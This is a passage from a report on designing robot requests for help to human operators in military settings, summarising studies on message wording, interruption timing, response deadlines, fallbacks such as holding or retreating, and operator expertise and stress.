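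Soldiers rated the greyed-out building display as significantly more usable but made more mistakes with it, so designers who only asked which display soldiers liked would have chosen the worse one. Barber and colleagues suggest that the surroundings help people identify an object, which is also a reason to avoid the tight crop of a possible target that the robots at Fort Knox reportedly sent.

Even with the better designs, soldiers gave many wrong answers. The researchers say the robot asked for help when "both options" seemed equally likely to it. If every request had only two options, guessing would have been right half the time, and soldiers did little better than that on buildings.

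The simulation also paused at each request until the soldier answered, so the experiment could not measure how many enemies a soldier would miss while looking at the robot's picture. Even so, four soldiers complained that the requests distracted them from their own task.

In a second part of the experiment, the simulation kept running while soldiers requested reports from the robot, as text or as an image. The text gave the number of threats and non-threats, while the image showed the scene with boxes around the threats. Seventeen soldiers chose text more often and twelve chose images, a split that could be due to chance. Some said text was quicker because they did not have to count. Most soldiers had a favourite format, but 25 of the 29 used both at least once. Requests should therefore probably include both a short text and a picture, with each operator able to choose which opens first.

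Soldiers asked for fewer reports when they were busiest. They requested 11.7 per stretch of route when 15 characters a minute appeared in front of them, 12.9 when 30 appeared, and 9.2 when 60 did. Barber and colleagues conclude that a robot should probably take account of what the soldier is doing instead of sending reports at a fixed rate.

The highlights were magenta and bright green, colours that did not occur in the scene. Two of the 29 soldiers had red-green colour deficiency, so letters such as A and B are useful alongside colours.

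### Choosing words the operator will understand

When no picture is available, for example because the operator is listening by radio, the wording has to identify the right object. The furniture robots did this with a method called inverse semantics. Language-understanding software normally takes a person's words and works out which action they mean. Tellex and colleagues ran such software in reverse, so that the robot starts with the action it needs and searches for words that a listener would connect with that action.

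The robots first had to know what they needed. Before and after every step of the assembly, they compared the actual positions of the parts with the expected ones. If a robot should have been holding a table leg and wasn't, the software looked up what a person could do about it, such as handing over the leg. It then generated possible sentences from a small grammar and gave each one a score:

score = fit between the words and the wanted action ÷ total fit between the words and every possible action

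Suppose the robot needs a white leg that is on a black table, and another white leg is on the floor. (The numbers are invented.) "Give me the white leg" fits both legs equally well, at 0.9 each, so its score is 0.9 ÷ 1.8 = 0.5. A listener would pick the correct leg half the time. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" might fit the correct leg at 0.8 and the other at 0.1, for a score of 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89. The robot therefore uses the longer sentence.

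If the robot looked only at how well the words fit the wanted leg, it would choose the shorter sentence, since 0.9 is more than 0.8. In this software, adding a phrase can never raise the fit, so that rule always favours short, vague requests. Dividing by the total makes the robot add words when they rule out a misunderstanding.

Tellex and colleagues first tested the sentences online. People saw a picture of a scene and a request, then chose which of five videos showed the action the robot needed. They were right 21 percent of the time with "Help me", about the rate expected from guessing. The figure was 47 percent with fixed templates such as "Please hand me part 2", 52 percent with words chosen only for their fit, and 64 percent with the full method. Requests written by people reached 94 percent. Many people confused the leg "near" the table with the leg "under" it.

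Sixteen people then worked in a room with the real robots for fifteen minutes each, while assembling something of their own. Their interventions were free of errors 57 percent of the time with "Please help me" and 78 percent of the time with inverse semantics (p = 0.039). People also seemed to respond faster with inverse semantics, taking 25 seconds instead of 33 on requests that didn't involve handing a part to a robot, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.092). The share of requests that they eventually satisfied rose from 70 to 80 percent, which could easily be chance. People could keep trying until they found what the robot needed, so vague requests mainly wasted their time.

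In combat, those wasted attempts could be dangerous. The method would also be harder to use there, because the furniture robots relied on a motion-capture system that tracked every part, robot and person in the room. A robot in a tunnel may be unable to detect what is in front of it, let alone work out what its operator can see. Even with motion capture, experimenters had to step in 39 times while the furniture robots worked, mostly to prevent damage or deal with software problems.

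Newer robots could use a large language model to write more natural requests. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) describes a system that generates a picture of its intended result before it starts, which gives a person time to correct a misunderstanding. But a language model can also fluently describe something that isn't there, so for a military robot it seems safer to take the position, options and deadline directly from the robot's own data and use the model only to arrange them.

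### Asking about something new

Sometimes a robot can't identify what it needs because it has never seen the thing its operator is talking about. *Army Research Enables Robots to Learn New Concepts* (U.S. Army, 2023) describes Army researchers' computational model, which lets robots ask soldiers clarifying questions to learn about unfamiliar objects and places during a mission.

How much a robot learns from its operator depends on what it asks. Suppose a soldier tells a robot to fetch the breaching kit, and it finds four unfamiliar cases, two green and two black. If it asks the soldier to repeat the instruction, it will probably hear "the breaching kit" again, and its chance of picking the right case will still be one in four. If it asks whether the kit is in a green case or a black one, the answer raises its chance to one in two. If it sent a picture of the cases labelled A to D, the soldier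 could identify the right one in a single reply.

Asking the operator to repeat an instruction makes sense only if the robot didn't hear it properly. The furniture trial did not test such requests, but it indirectly supports asking specific questions, since "Please help me" also left people to work out what the robot was missing.

A robot should also ask only questions whose answers could change what it does. If the robot in the tunnel would avoid the heap whether it was rubble or a collapsed wall, it has no reason to ask which. It should ask whether the left side is safe, because the answer would determine which way it goes.

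### Sight, sound, speech and touch

Pictures explain a problem well but are poor at getting the attention of someone who is looking elsewhere. Barber and colleagues cite a field study in which soldiers found visual displays easier to follow and remember than spoken information, and had better situation awareness with them. But soldiers have to look down to see a screen, which is a particular problem on foot.

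Speech lets operators keep their eyes on their surroundings. The furniture robots said "Excuse me" before each request, and the researchers also projected the words on a large screen in case people misheard. One participant reported being able to focus on the other task and still hear when a robot needed help. But soldiers may have to listen over gunfire, engines and other radio traffic, and a spoken message is gone if they miss it.

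Vibration, for example from a belt or wristband, can reach an operator in the dark or in a noisy place without giving off light or much sound. It can't convey much more than that a robot needs attention and perhaps how urgently. A sensible combination might be a vibration to announce the request, a few spoken words to identify the robot and the problem, and a picture that stays on the screen until the operator can look.

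The best channel probably also depends on what the operator is doing. McFarlane's *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (2002) cites an experiment in which on-screen messages disrupted people typing data into a computer more than telephone calls or visitors did. This suggests that a robot should speak to an operator who is studying photographs and send text to one who is talking on the radio. Barber and colleagues note that researchers know little about how each channel affects soldiers' most critical tasks, so this is a reasonable guess that the Army would have to test.

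### When to interrupt

Interruptions can also make people forget what they were doing. McFarlane describes a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit that was going through its preflight checklist when air traffic control called with new taxiing instructions and a warning about wind. The crew did not go back to the checklist and took off without setting the flaps properly, and the aircraft crashed. A robot's question about debris could similarly make an operator forget to warn a squad about something in a photograph.

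McFarlane compared four ways of timing interruptions. Thirty-six people played a computer game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy. Each 4.5-minute trial had 59 jumpers and 80 interruptions, about one every 3.4 seconds. During each interruption, they had to match a shape by colour or form while the game continued out of sight.

With the immediate method, the matching task appeared at once and people had to do it. With the negotiated method, it flashed up for 0.15 seconds, and people chose when to open it. With the mediated method, software generally held it until few jumpers were on the screen. The scheduled method released any waiting tasks every 25 seconds.

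People saved significantly more jumpers with the negotiated method than with any of the others. One participant, for example, saved 80 out of 118 jumpers in two trials with no interruptions, 65 with the negotiated method, 46 each with the immediate and mediated methods, and 39 with the scheduled method. But people completed the matching tasks soonest with the immediate method. McFarlane concludes that it is generally best to let people choose, unless small differences in how quickly they respond are critical.

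The mediated method, in which software waits for a quiet moment to interrupt, had disappointing results. But the software judged how busy people were only by counting jumpers, and a better measure might work better. *A framework for context-sensitive coordination of human interruptions in human-computer interaction* reports that people resumed their main task significantly sooner when software coordinated the interruptions.

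Most of McFarlane's participants were students, and the interruptions were unrelated to the game and equally important. Robots' requests vary much more. McFarlane cites design advice for US Navy command systems that recommends minimizing interruptions, making an alert as noticeable as it is important, and letting the user decide when to respond.

For most requests, including the one about debris, a brief vibration and a marker on the map should be enough, and the operator can open the message when ready. A stronger alert, such as a loud tone and a message that opens by itself, would suit a robot that has stopped in the open with a casualty on board. Routine reports can wait for a fixed time, such as every fifteen minutes. The robot should grade each request by what will be lost by waiting. A broken camera may be a serious fault, but it isn't urgent if the robot is parked behind a wall.

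### The Coventry alert study

An alert can also show an operator that no action is needed. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people monitor simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine driverless cars, for fifteen minutes each. Each car had its own video on a large screen, with a timer showing how long it had been stationary and text such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". A green border meant the car was moving, and a red one meant it might be unable to continue. After ten seconds at a standstill, the border usually turned amber, which meant the car would probably move again. Participants could call another operator to help a car that seemed stuck.

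The researchers left out the amber alert in the last event for one car in each session. They expected people to miss more cars that needed help. Instead, people intervened significantly more often without the alert, both when the car needed help (p = 0.004) and when it did not (p = 0.002), so the alert had reduced necessary interventions as well as unnecessary ones.

Bogg and Birrell attribute this to people's urge to act when something seems unfinished. They say the alert relieves that urge by suggesting that the car is aware of its situation. A simpler explanation is what the colours meant. Amber meant that the stop was probably temporary, so people had a good reason to wait. Without the alert, the border presumably stayed green, the colour for a moving car, even though the car had stopped. People may have concluded that the car hadn't detected the stop. The missing alerts also always came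 in the final event, so fatigue or practice could have contributed.

The text messages had a stronger effect than the colours. When a car asked for help, people intervened 92 percent of the time, and when it did not ask, they left it alone 94 percent of the time. Requests can therefore get operators to act, but operators may not notice a robot that should have asked for help and didn't.

Of the unnecessary interventions, 53.7 percent involved cars that had stopped to pick up or drop off passengers. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and participants could not see the passengers' progress. One participant said that as time passed without news, it became easier to believe that the car had broken down. A military robot that stops for a good reason should therefore report the reason and send occasional updates, such as "Holding behind wall as ordered, patrol still passing".

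Bogg and Birrell recommend a confirming message when a vehicle is performing as expected and no message when it is uncertain. That may work for a car on a monitored road, but it is a poor rule for combat, where jamming or the destruction of the robot would also produce no message, and the operator could not tell these apart from uncertainty. A robot should therefore send a message when it is uncertain.

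### Setting a deadline

The deadline for an answer should give a busy operator a fair chance to respond, but it should come before waiting becomes worse than the robot's fallback.

The furniture robots waited 60 seconds, and people satisfied 76 of their 102 requests in that time. An operator with ten robots would satisfy far fewer requests within a minute. In the earlier queue calculation, a new request can have up to nine others ahead of it. Across all these cases, 57 percent of requests wait more than a minute before the operator starts on them, and 11 percent wait more than five minutes. With five robots, 19 percent wait more than a minute.

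A one-minute deadline would therefore trigger the fallback for most requests in the larger team. If a robot can't safely wait longer than a minute, it will usually use its fallback, so designers should put more effort into the fallback than into the message.

The robot should also get a receipt when its message arrives, which the operator's device could send automatically. If the robot gets a receipt but no answer, the operator is probably busy, and waiting may be worthwhile. If no receipt comes, the link has probably failed, and waiting in the same place may not help. The receipt is another transmission that an enemy might trace, so commanders may sometimes want to switch receipts off.

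### What to do when no answer comes

The simplest fallback is to hold, or stay put until somebody answers. This suits a robot that is hidden and in nobody's way, such as the one in the tunnel. It is a bad choice on an exposed hillside or in a lane that other vehicles need, as when the Waymo cars waited at dark junctions. Holding also uses battery power, so the robot needs to leave while it still has enough to get back.

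A retreat takes the robot back over ground it has already crossed, which is usually safer than going on. But the ground may have changed since then, and a robot that drives straight back to its squad can lead an enemy there. It may be better to choose a retreat point some distance from the soldiers before the mission starts.

A third possibility is for the robot to continue with a safe part of the task. When their 60 seconds ran out, the furniture robots withdrew the request aloud and started on other work. The robot in the tunnel could photograph a side passage while it waits for an answer about the debris. It should update or withdraw its request when it moves, because the operator may otherwise reply "keep to the left wall" when the robot is facing a different wall.

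The robot could also pass the request to another person. This works best when the message is complete, since the second person may know nothing about the mission. The first operator's screen should show that someone else has taken the request, so the robot doesn't get conflicting answers. The second person must also know enough to answer the request. Tellex and colleagues suggest robots could send simple requests to untrained users and harder ones to technical support.

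If the link has failed and the robot has no other way to communicate, it should usually go back to the last place where it had a signal and send the request again from there. This works both when a tunnel blocks the radio and when a short-range jammer does. If the way back is dangerous, the robot should hold under cover, and it can do other safe work if its orders already allow it. It should not keep sending the same message, because every attempt gives the enemy another chance to find it.

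A robot can combine these fallbacks. The scout might wait five minutes for an answer, photograph the side passage, and then back out when its battery reaches the level it needs for the return. Nobody seems to have compared them in a trial with soldiers, so for now the choice depends mainly on the terrain and the mission.

### Why silence can't approve the use of force

No fallback may include firing a weapon without permission, because the robot can infer almost nothing from silence about what the operator wants. The operator may be wounded, helping another robot, or still deciding whether the picture shows a soldier or a farmer. The message may never have arrived. If silence counted as approval after one minute, more than half of the requests in the queue of ten robots would take effect before the operator had begun to look at them. The rule would remove human judgement most often when operators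 were busiest, which is also when the robots' pictures are likely to be confusing.

An enemy could also exploit the rule by jamming the link after the robot had asked, which would in effect give the robot permission to fire, perhaps while civilians or friendly troops were walking into view. If silence counts as refusal, jamming can only stop the robot from firing. People could die as a result of that too, but commanders can plan for it by not relying on the robot alone to protect anyone.

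The strongest argument for letting a robot act without an answer concerns threats such as incoming missiles, which leave no time for a person to reply. Even then, treating silence as approval is a poor solution, because the robot would still have to wait for the deadline to pass. If commanders want a machine to respond within a second, someone with the authority has to approve that beforehand, within set limits, so that the robot acts on a decision a person actually made.

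A robot without permission to fire can still move behind cover, keep the target in view and warn nearby soldiers. It should also show the operator that it is holding fire because it has had no answer, so that nobody assumes it has dealt with the threat.

A late approval can be as dangerous as no answer. If an operator takes ninety seconds to approve an attack on a vehicle, the vehicle may have driven off and an ambulance may have taken its place. Each approval should therefore apply only to one numbered request, one target and a short period. If the answer arrives after that period has ended, the robot should send a new picture and ask again.

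## How operators answer, and whether their help improves the result

A clear, well-timed request helps only if the operator's answer improves the result. The tunnel robot's operator may never answer, may reply after the robot has started backing out, or may send it along a wall that is about to collapse. The operator may also give the right answer when the robot would have got over the heap without it. Jiang and colleagues found that even among the learned alerts in the Spot trial, more than a third did not lead to useful help.

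### What an answer is worth

The decision rule compared a robot's chances of success with and without help, and assumed that the help would arrive. If the robot tries alone whenever no answer comes, a request is worth:

chance of an answer in time × (chance of success with the answer − chance of success alone) × loss from failure

Late and missing answers lower the first term, and wrong answers lower the second. If the robot didn't need help, the difference in brackets is close to zero.

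In the earlier invented example, the robot had a 0.6 chance of success alone and a 0.9 chance with help, failure was a loss of 100, and asking was a loss of 15. If the operator answers in time 70 percent of the time, the request is worth 0.7 × 0.3 × 100 = 21, so the robot should still ask. But if the answers raise the chance of success only to 0.7, the request is worth 7 and the robot should carry on alone. If hurried answers lower the chance to 0.5, the request is worth −7, so asking does harm even if interrupting the operator involves no loss.

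A robot therefore needs some estimate of how good its operator's answers are.

### Novices and experts in simulated tunnels

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) measured how well 27 people with different levels of experience helped a robot. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics or AI but had never used the study's simulator, and five were experienced. The CSIRO team later used these people's behaviour to build its simulated operators.

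Each person watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could place a waypoint when they thought it needed help. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements beforehand, so everyone saw the same thing until they intervened. Each tunnel contained a planned failure, such as a dead end or a narrow passage where the robot got stuck. A person could intervene only once per tunnel, and doing so ended the session in that tunnel. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot covered.

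Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other operators, often because the robot had paused or come close to a wall. Experienced operators gave it more time to recover on its own. One of them later thought they should have waited even longer, because the robot seemed about to correct itself.

Experienced people also placed their waypoints more consistently and pointed the robot away from trouble. Novices and intermediates often pointed it the wrong way, and in the first tunnel they sent it into the narrow passage where it would get stuck. The robot covered significantly more ground than it did alone after help from experienced or intermediate people, but not after help from novices (p = 0.13). Some novices' interventions made the result worse.

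In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with people's help. It had no serious trouble until late in the mission, when it went back down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a short new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected the mistake.

Confidence poorly predicted who gave good help. On a scale of 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on average, experienced people at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2, though only 19 people answered. A robot that chose its helper by self-rated confidence would often pick a novice.

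The evidence that novices are poor helpers is weaker than it looks. Novices could intervene only once, so one who stepped in early could not help when the robot really got stuck. Judging by the published degrees of freedom, the analysis also appears to have treated each person's four missions as the work of four different people, and to have compared people with a single solo run by the robot in each tunnel. Both choices overstate how certain the differences are.

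After the session, 25 of the 27 participants said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most preferred the robot to ask instead of leaving them to decide when to step in. This preference seemed stronger among novices, who had relied on obvious signs such as a robot standing still, while experienced people were more inclined to step in unasked. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study had only five experienced people and could easily have missed a real one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that an interface should allow both requests and unprompted interventions.

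That conclusion seems right, although no robot in the study asked for help. A request at the moment of failure would probably have improved the novices' timing, but they still would not have known where to put the waypoint. To help with that, the robot would need to offer them a choice of routes. In the third tunnel, the robot would probably never have asked, because it was moving normally and had no sign that anything was wrong.

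### Search missions with and without an operator

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) provide the best field comparison of robots working with and without an operator, in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. They analysed 16 missions based on DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots search underground spaces for objects such as ropes, helmets, and mannequins that represent survivors. Four were hour-long cave missions that had no comparison group. The other twelve were half-hour missions on an outdoor course, six with an operator directing the robots and six without.

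Most missions used three ground robots, and two used four. In both conditions, the operator checked the robots' pictures of possible objects and submitted the finds. In the missions without direction, the operator could do nothing else, even when a robot was stuck. The same two operators took part throughout, and each had experience from about 100 missions.

Robinson and colleagues report that the teams found 90 of 96 objects with direction and 81 without, but their mission-by-mission lists add up to 79 without direction. The difference matches two objects that the operator confirmed only after time had run out.

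| Objects found, out of 16 | With direction | Without direction |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

In three of the six pairs, the robots found as many objects without an operator's direction as with it. Seven of the eleven extra objects came from one pair, in which an added obstacle narrowed the way into part of the course. The undirected robots made little progress beyond it, while the operator got a robot through. One operator said it would have been enough to drive the robot past the obstacle, or perhaps to give it a couple of waypoints. If the robots had been able to ask for help at that gap, a single request might have provided most of the benefit of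 having an operator.

The directed teams also covered about 11 percent more ground and found their first object sooner, after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds. There were two emergency stops for safety in the directed missions and three in the others, too few to support much of a conclusion.

Directing the robots also had drawbacks. The operators reported significantly higher mental demand, time pressure and effort. On average, they took 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new picture, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they weren't directing. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds on average to submit the find, compared with 31 seconds. Nobody had told them to hurry, but the extra time could have mattered if the picture had shown a wounded soldier.

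The interviews suggest that operators sometimes step in for reasons other than the robot needing help. One felt a stronger urge to intervene on a day when he was in a worse mood, though he wasn't sure whether the reason was his mood or a harder course. Another recalled an earlier cave mission in which operators who didn't trust the robots took control, causing the robots to roll over and damage their hardware. After watching the undirected missions, both operators thought more highly of the robots, and one resolved to leave them alone "unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene".

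These results apply only partly to combat. The course had rocks, ramps and fences but no enemy, safety staff followed every robot, and the researchers had set up the radio relays beforehand. Less experienced operators would probably have helped less. The operators also chose when to step in, so the comparison shows the value of having someone in charge but doesn't show how much it helps to answer a robot's requests.

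### The Central Florida simulations

*An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) summarises research on the same question by the University of Central Florida for the US Army. In the first experiment, small robotic vehicles drove through a 1:35 scale model of an Iraqi city. The job had three parts: detecting an object that might matter and stopping the robot, identifying the object, and choosing an action under the rules of engagement, the orders that set out what soldiers may do.

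In the manual condition, the operator detected the object, identified it, and chose the action. In the autonomous condition, software did all three, though the operator could overrule its identification and choice of action. In the collaborative condition, the software detected the object and chose the action, and the operator identified it. The collaborative condition resembles a robot stopping to ask its operator what an object is.

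Detection was correct 37 percent of the time in the manual condition, 67 percent in the autonomous condition and 58 percent in the collaborative one. The manual result shows how much an operator can miss while also controlling a robot. Software did the detecting in both of the other conditions, so the nine-point gap between them is harder to explain and may be due to chance.

The collaborative condition did best at identifying the object and choosing an action, except when the operator's workload was high. A soldier's answers can therefore be the most useful part of the system when the soldier has time to give them, but can stop being useful when the soldier is busiest. The overview doesn't give figures for this result or the number of participants.

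The original study, *Safe Operation of Autonomous Robot Teams* (Keebler, Jentsch and colleagues, 2011), was a presentation to an Army review board, and its public record contains no figures that could confirm the percentages. We have them only from the overview, which shares two authors with the study. Detection software has improved greatly since then, so the 67 percent is out of date. The 37 percent may be less so, since it depends mostly on human attention.

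A second experiment used a computer simulation to compare two ways of involving the operator when pedestrians crossed a robot's path. With management by consent, the robot always stopped, suggested an action and waited for the operator to approve or change it. With management by exception, it carried out its choice unless the operator overruled it. A third condition left everything to the robot. The robot's choices were right 90 percent of the time in some missions and 60 percent in others.

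Management by exception produced significantly more correct actions than either alternative. When the robot was usually right, operators who had to approve every action tended to change good suggestions. Suppose an operator changes one suggestion in five without being able to tell good from bad. If the robot is right 90 percent of the time, then out of every 100 suggestions the operator will spoil 18 good ones and correct at most 2 bad ones. If the robot is right only 60 percent of the time, the operator will spoil 12 and correct at most 8.

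People performed worse with management by consent than with full autonomy, yet they trusted management by consent more. A commander should therefore not decide how often robots ask based on which arrangement operators find comfortable.

The result is a good argument against asking for approval of routine movements. It doesn't apply to firing weapons, for which silence can't count as approval.

### Acting on requests and trusting silence

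Requests also affect what operators do between requests. Human factors researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means trusting that all is well when the alarm is silent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* credits these definitions to Meyer's work of 2001 and 2004. An operator who complies with a robot answers its requests promptly, and one who relies on it leaves it alone until it asks for help.

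In principle, each habit should depend on a different kind of error. In an invented example, a cautious robot meets 100 obstacles and needs help with 10 of them. It asks for help with 9 of those 10, but also with 27 of the 90 it could handle alone. Only 25 percent of its 36 requests are necessary, so a busy operator has some reason to let them wait. But it needs help in only one of the 64 cases where it doesn't ask, so the operator can safely look elsewhere when it is silent.

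A reluctant robot asks for help in 5 of the 10 cases where it is in trouble and in 1 of the 90 where it isn't. Five of its six requests are necessary, so the operator should answer every request at once. But the robot is in trouble in 5 of the 94 cases where it doesn't ask, so the operator should check on it more often.

An operator's compliance (responding to requests) and reliance (leaving the robot unchecked when it is silent) are not fully independent. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports experiments in which misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both, perhaps because they make the whole system seem unreliable. An operator who gets many unnecessary requests may therefore answer slowly and also keep checking on the robot, in which case the requests save no attention.

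Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked while they flew a simulated drone (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). One group had no help monitoring the drone's systems, one had a perfect monitor, and two had monitors that were right 60 percent of the time, one with false alerts and the other with misses. The results were consistent with the distinction between compliance and reliance.

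*Five Things You Should Know About Soldier–Robot Teaming* (Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues, 2008) describes Army studies by Chen and Terrence in which people looked for targets near their own vehicle while operating a robot. An aid that signalled the direction of possible targets, through a vibrating belt with or without a visual display, raised correct identifications from 52 to 84 percent. The researchers then tested two aids that were right only 60 percent of the time. One erred mostly by giving false alarms, and the other mostly by missing targets.

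Neither misses nor false alarms did more harm on average, because people reacted to them in opposite ways. Those who were confident that they could control their attention did better with the aid that missed targets, apparently because they kept looking for themselves, but they ignored the aid that gave false alarms even when it could have helped. Less confident people made better use of the aid that gave false alarms, but relied too much on the other aid when it gave no alert.

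Another Army simulation tested RoboLeader, a software agent that watches several robots and suggests new routes for them. People did worse at searching for targets when RoboLeader missed problems than when it gave false alarms. Barnes and colleagues explain that people could dismiss a false alarm with a glance at the map, but those who expected misses had to keep checking the map and neglected their search.

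How long the operator takes to recognise an unnecessary request therefore seems to matter a good deal. Designers can let the robot ask fairly readily if the operator can dismiss such a request by glancing at a good picture. But if the operator has to open a camera view and work out where the robot is each time, they will probably learn to ignore requests that come just as often, as happened with the battery question in Fong's study.

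Robots that ask reliably create a different problem, because their operators have good reason to check on them less often. Suppose one robot fails to ask in 5 cases out of 100, and its operator checks on it every 5 minutes. The failures go unnoticed for about 2.5 minutes each on average, or 12.5 minutes in total. A better robot fails to ask in only 1 case out of 100, but its operator trusts it and checks only once an hour. That failure goes unnoticed for about 30 minutes on average, so the better robot loses more time.

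*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes such over-reliance as a recognised cause of bad outcomes. The operators in the search missions could not safely have assumed that a silent robot was working either. One said he could not tell that a robot had a motor fault until he got to it and saw that it hadn't moved. He wanted an alert system so that he could reach such robots sooner.

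### Training, and how much to keep watching

Having operators watch their robots all the time may not solve the problem, because people who watch still miss a lot. In the third CSIRO tunnel, most people failed to correct the robot's wrong turn, although they had only one robot and no other task. Watching also takes attention from other tasks. In the Army's vehicle studies, people found fewer targets near their own vehicle as the robot's task became more demanding. People who steered the robot by hand found more of the robot's targets than those who let it drive itself, but they missed threats close to their own vehicle.

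Requests probably work better when combined with short, regular checks. If an operator spends 6 seconds on each of ten robots every 10 minutes, the checks take up 10 percent of the operator's time. In the earlier queue calculation, an operator with ten robots was free only 17 percent of the time, so the checks would use more than half of that free time. An operator with five robots would have plenty of time for them.

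The operator's own device could do some of the checking by flagging any robot that has not come closer to its goal for several minutes, even if the robot has not detected a problem. This would catch a failed motor, and perhaps a robot that has turned back into a tunnel it has already explored. It would also flag robots that are waiting on purpose, unless they had reported why.

Operators may also stay more alert if they keep some of the work. Researchers from George Mason University and the Army tested software that took over the search for targets in drone images only when the operator had begun to miss changes on another display. According to the 2008 overview by Barnes and colleagues, operators had better situation awareness this way than when the software always did the search or never did. A robot might refer more decisions to an operator with time to spare, though nobody in these studies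 tested that with requests for help.

Training should start by letting new operators watch the robots work alone. Both operators in the search missions learned from this, even though they had already completed about 100 missions, and one recommended it for newcomers. Watching should show novices how often a paused robot recovers without their help. They would then need to practice placing waypoints, because deciding where to send a robot is a separate skill from knowing when to step in.

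Exercises should also include robots that fail without asking for help. An operator who has practised only with robots that always ask will learn to assume that a silent robot is safe. Instructors could tell trainees how often a robot's requests are necessary and how often it gets into trouble without sending one. They should time how long each trainee takes to answer a request and, separately, to notice a silent failure. The results with the vibrating belt suggest that some people will be good at one and poor at the other, and will need different practice.

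## Testing the interface under stress

Most of the people in the experiments described so far were rested, safe and sitting at a desk. An interface that works for them may not work for soldiers who are tired, out of breath and afraid, because they may overlook a request or press the first answer on the list. An easy test can also make the worse of two designs look like the better one.

An experiment with a simulated ground robot shows how this can happen. In *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaissance Mission* (Chen, Drexler and colleagues, 2008), 64 students looked for soldiers in a town, sometimes with software that listed possible targets. Some students also had to listen for their call sign in radio messages. Averaged across groups, students without the radio task identified about 86 percent of targets with the software and 89 percent without it, so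 the software did not appear to help. Students with the radio task identified about 90 percent with the software and 82 percent without it. This interaction was statistically significant.

Seemingly harmless changes to the test environment can mislead testers too. Singh (2025) simulated several ways of combining people and AI, and measured results such as how many improvised bombs the team hit. Enlarging the map greatly changed how well some designs did compared with others, even though the density of bombs stayed the same.

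### Workload and stress

Workload comes from an operator's tasks, whereas stress is the bodily and mental response to a threat, or to demands that seem more than the person can handle. An operator running ten robots in a quiet classroom has a high workload but may feel little stress, while a soldier hiding from a patrol has almost nothing to do and may be terrified. If a test raises both at once, engineers won't know whether to send fewer requests or to make each one easier to notice and understand.

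Stress can narrow attention. In *Perceptual Narrowing During Simulated Pressure-Chamber Exposure* (1971), Weltman, Smith and Egstrom put people in a pressure chamber and led them to believe they were on a simulated 60-foot dive, although the pressure never changed. The participants did about as well as a comparison group on a task in front of them, but detected fewer lights at the edge of their vision. A frightened operator may similarly keep watching one robot's video and miss a request in the corner of the screen.

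Stress can also make people decide too soon. In Keinan's *Decision Making Under Stress* (1987), 101 students solved multiple-choice problems on a computer, some under threat of electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before they had looked at every option. An operator under fire might also choose before reading every option in a robot's request, which is a reason to put the safest option first.

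Extreme stress also impairs memory. Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004) studied trainees at a US military survival school, who went through one interrogation with physical confrontation and one without. A day after their release from the mock prison camp, 62 percent of those tested with a live line-up recognised the milder interrogator, but only 30 percent recognised the harsher one. Operators may therefore forget what a robot told them a few minutes earlier, so the interface should keep past requests and answers easy to find.

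None of these experiments involved robots, and soldiers with combat experience may react less strongly than students or trainees. Mild stress can even help by keeping people alert during a dull task. An army therefore has to measure how much stress affects the way its operators answer requests.

### Ways to create stress

Time pressure is the easiest stress to add, since researchers only have to shorten the deadline for each answer. People hurry as they would in a fight, but nobody gets hurt if they answer late.

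Competing tasks are almost as easy. Besides the radio messages, Chen and colleagues gave some students four moving gauges to watch and reset. Prewett, Johnson and colleagues (2010) explain in *Managing workload in human–robot interaction* that two tasks are more likely to interfere if they use the same sense, so radio messages will test spoken requests more severely than gauges will. But competing tasks mainly raise workload, and people may stay quite calm while handling them.

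Testers can play recordings of gunfire and engines to check whether operators hear a spoken request or a warning tone over the noise. But people soon learn that recorded shots are harmless, and playing them at their true volume could damage hearing.

To study fatigue, researchers can test soldiers after a night without sleep or at the end of a long march. Tired people react more slowly and sometimes miss things, which a short test in the morning won't reveal. Testing for fatigue takes a lot of the soldiers' time, and some of them tire much faster than others.

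Physical exertion can reproduce some of the bodily effects of stress within minutes, without the fear. A soldier who has just sprinted with a heavy pack is breathing hard and has unsteady hands, so small buttons become difficult to press. Exertion also suits tests for the many operators who will work on foot or in moving vehicles. *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012), a study of 53 works for the Canadian defence department, listed operators in mobile environments among the subjects that needed more research.

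Researchers can add some fear with a mild threat, such as warning participants that they could receive a small electric shock at any moment or making them perform in front of an unfriendly panel. This can make participants anxious, but unlike a soldier in an ambush, they know that they can leave and that the researchers won't let them come to serious harm.

Laboratories can reproduce a degraded radio link better than any other part of combat, because software can delay the video, drop frames or cut the connection as a jammer might. In the studies that Prewett and colleagues reviewed, delays and low frame rates generally slowed people down and increased their errors. But laboratory software usually follows a script, so it doesn't reproduce an enemy's ability to start jamming at the worst moment.

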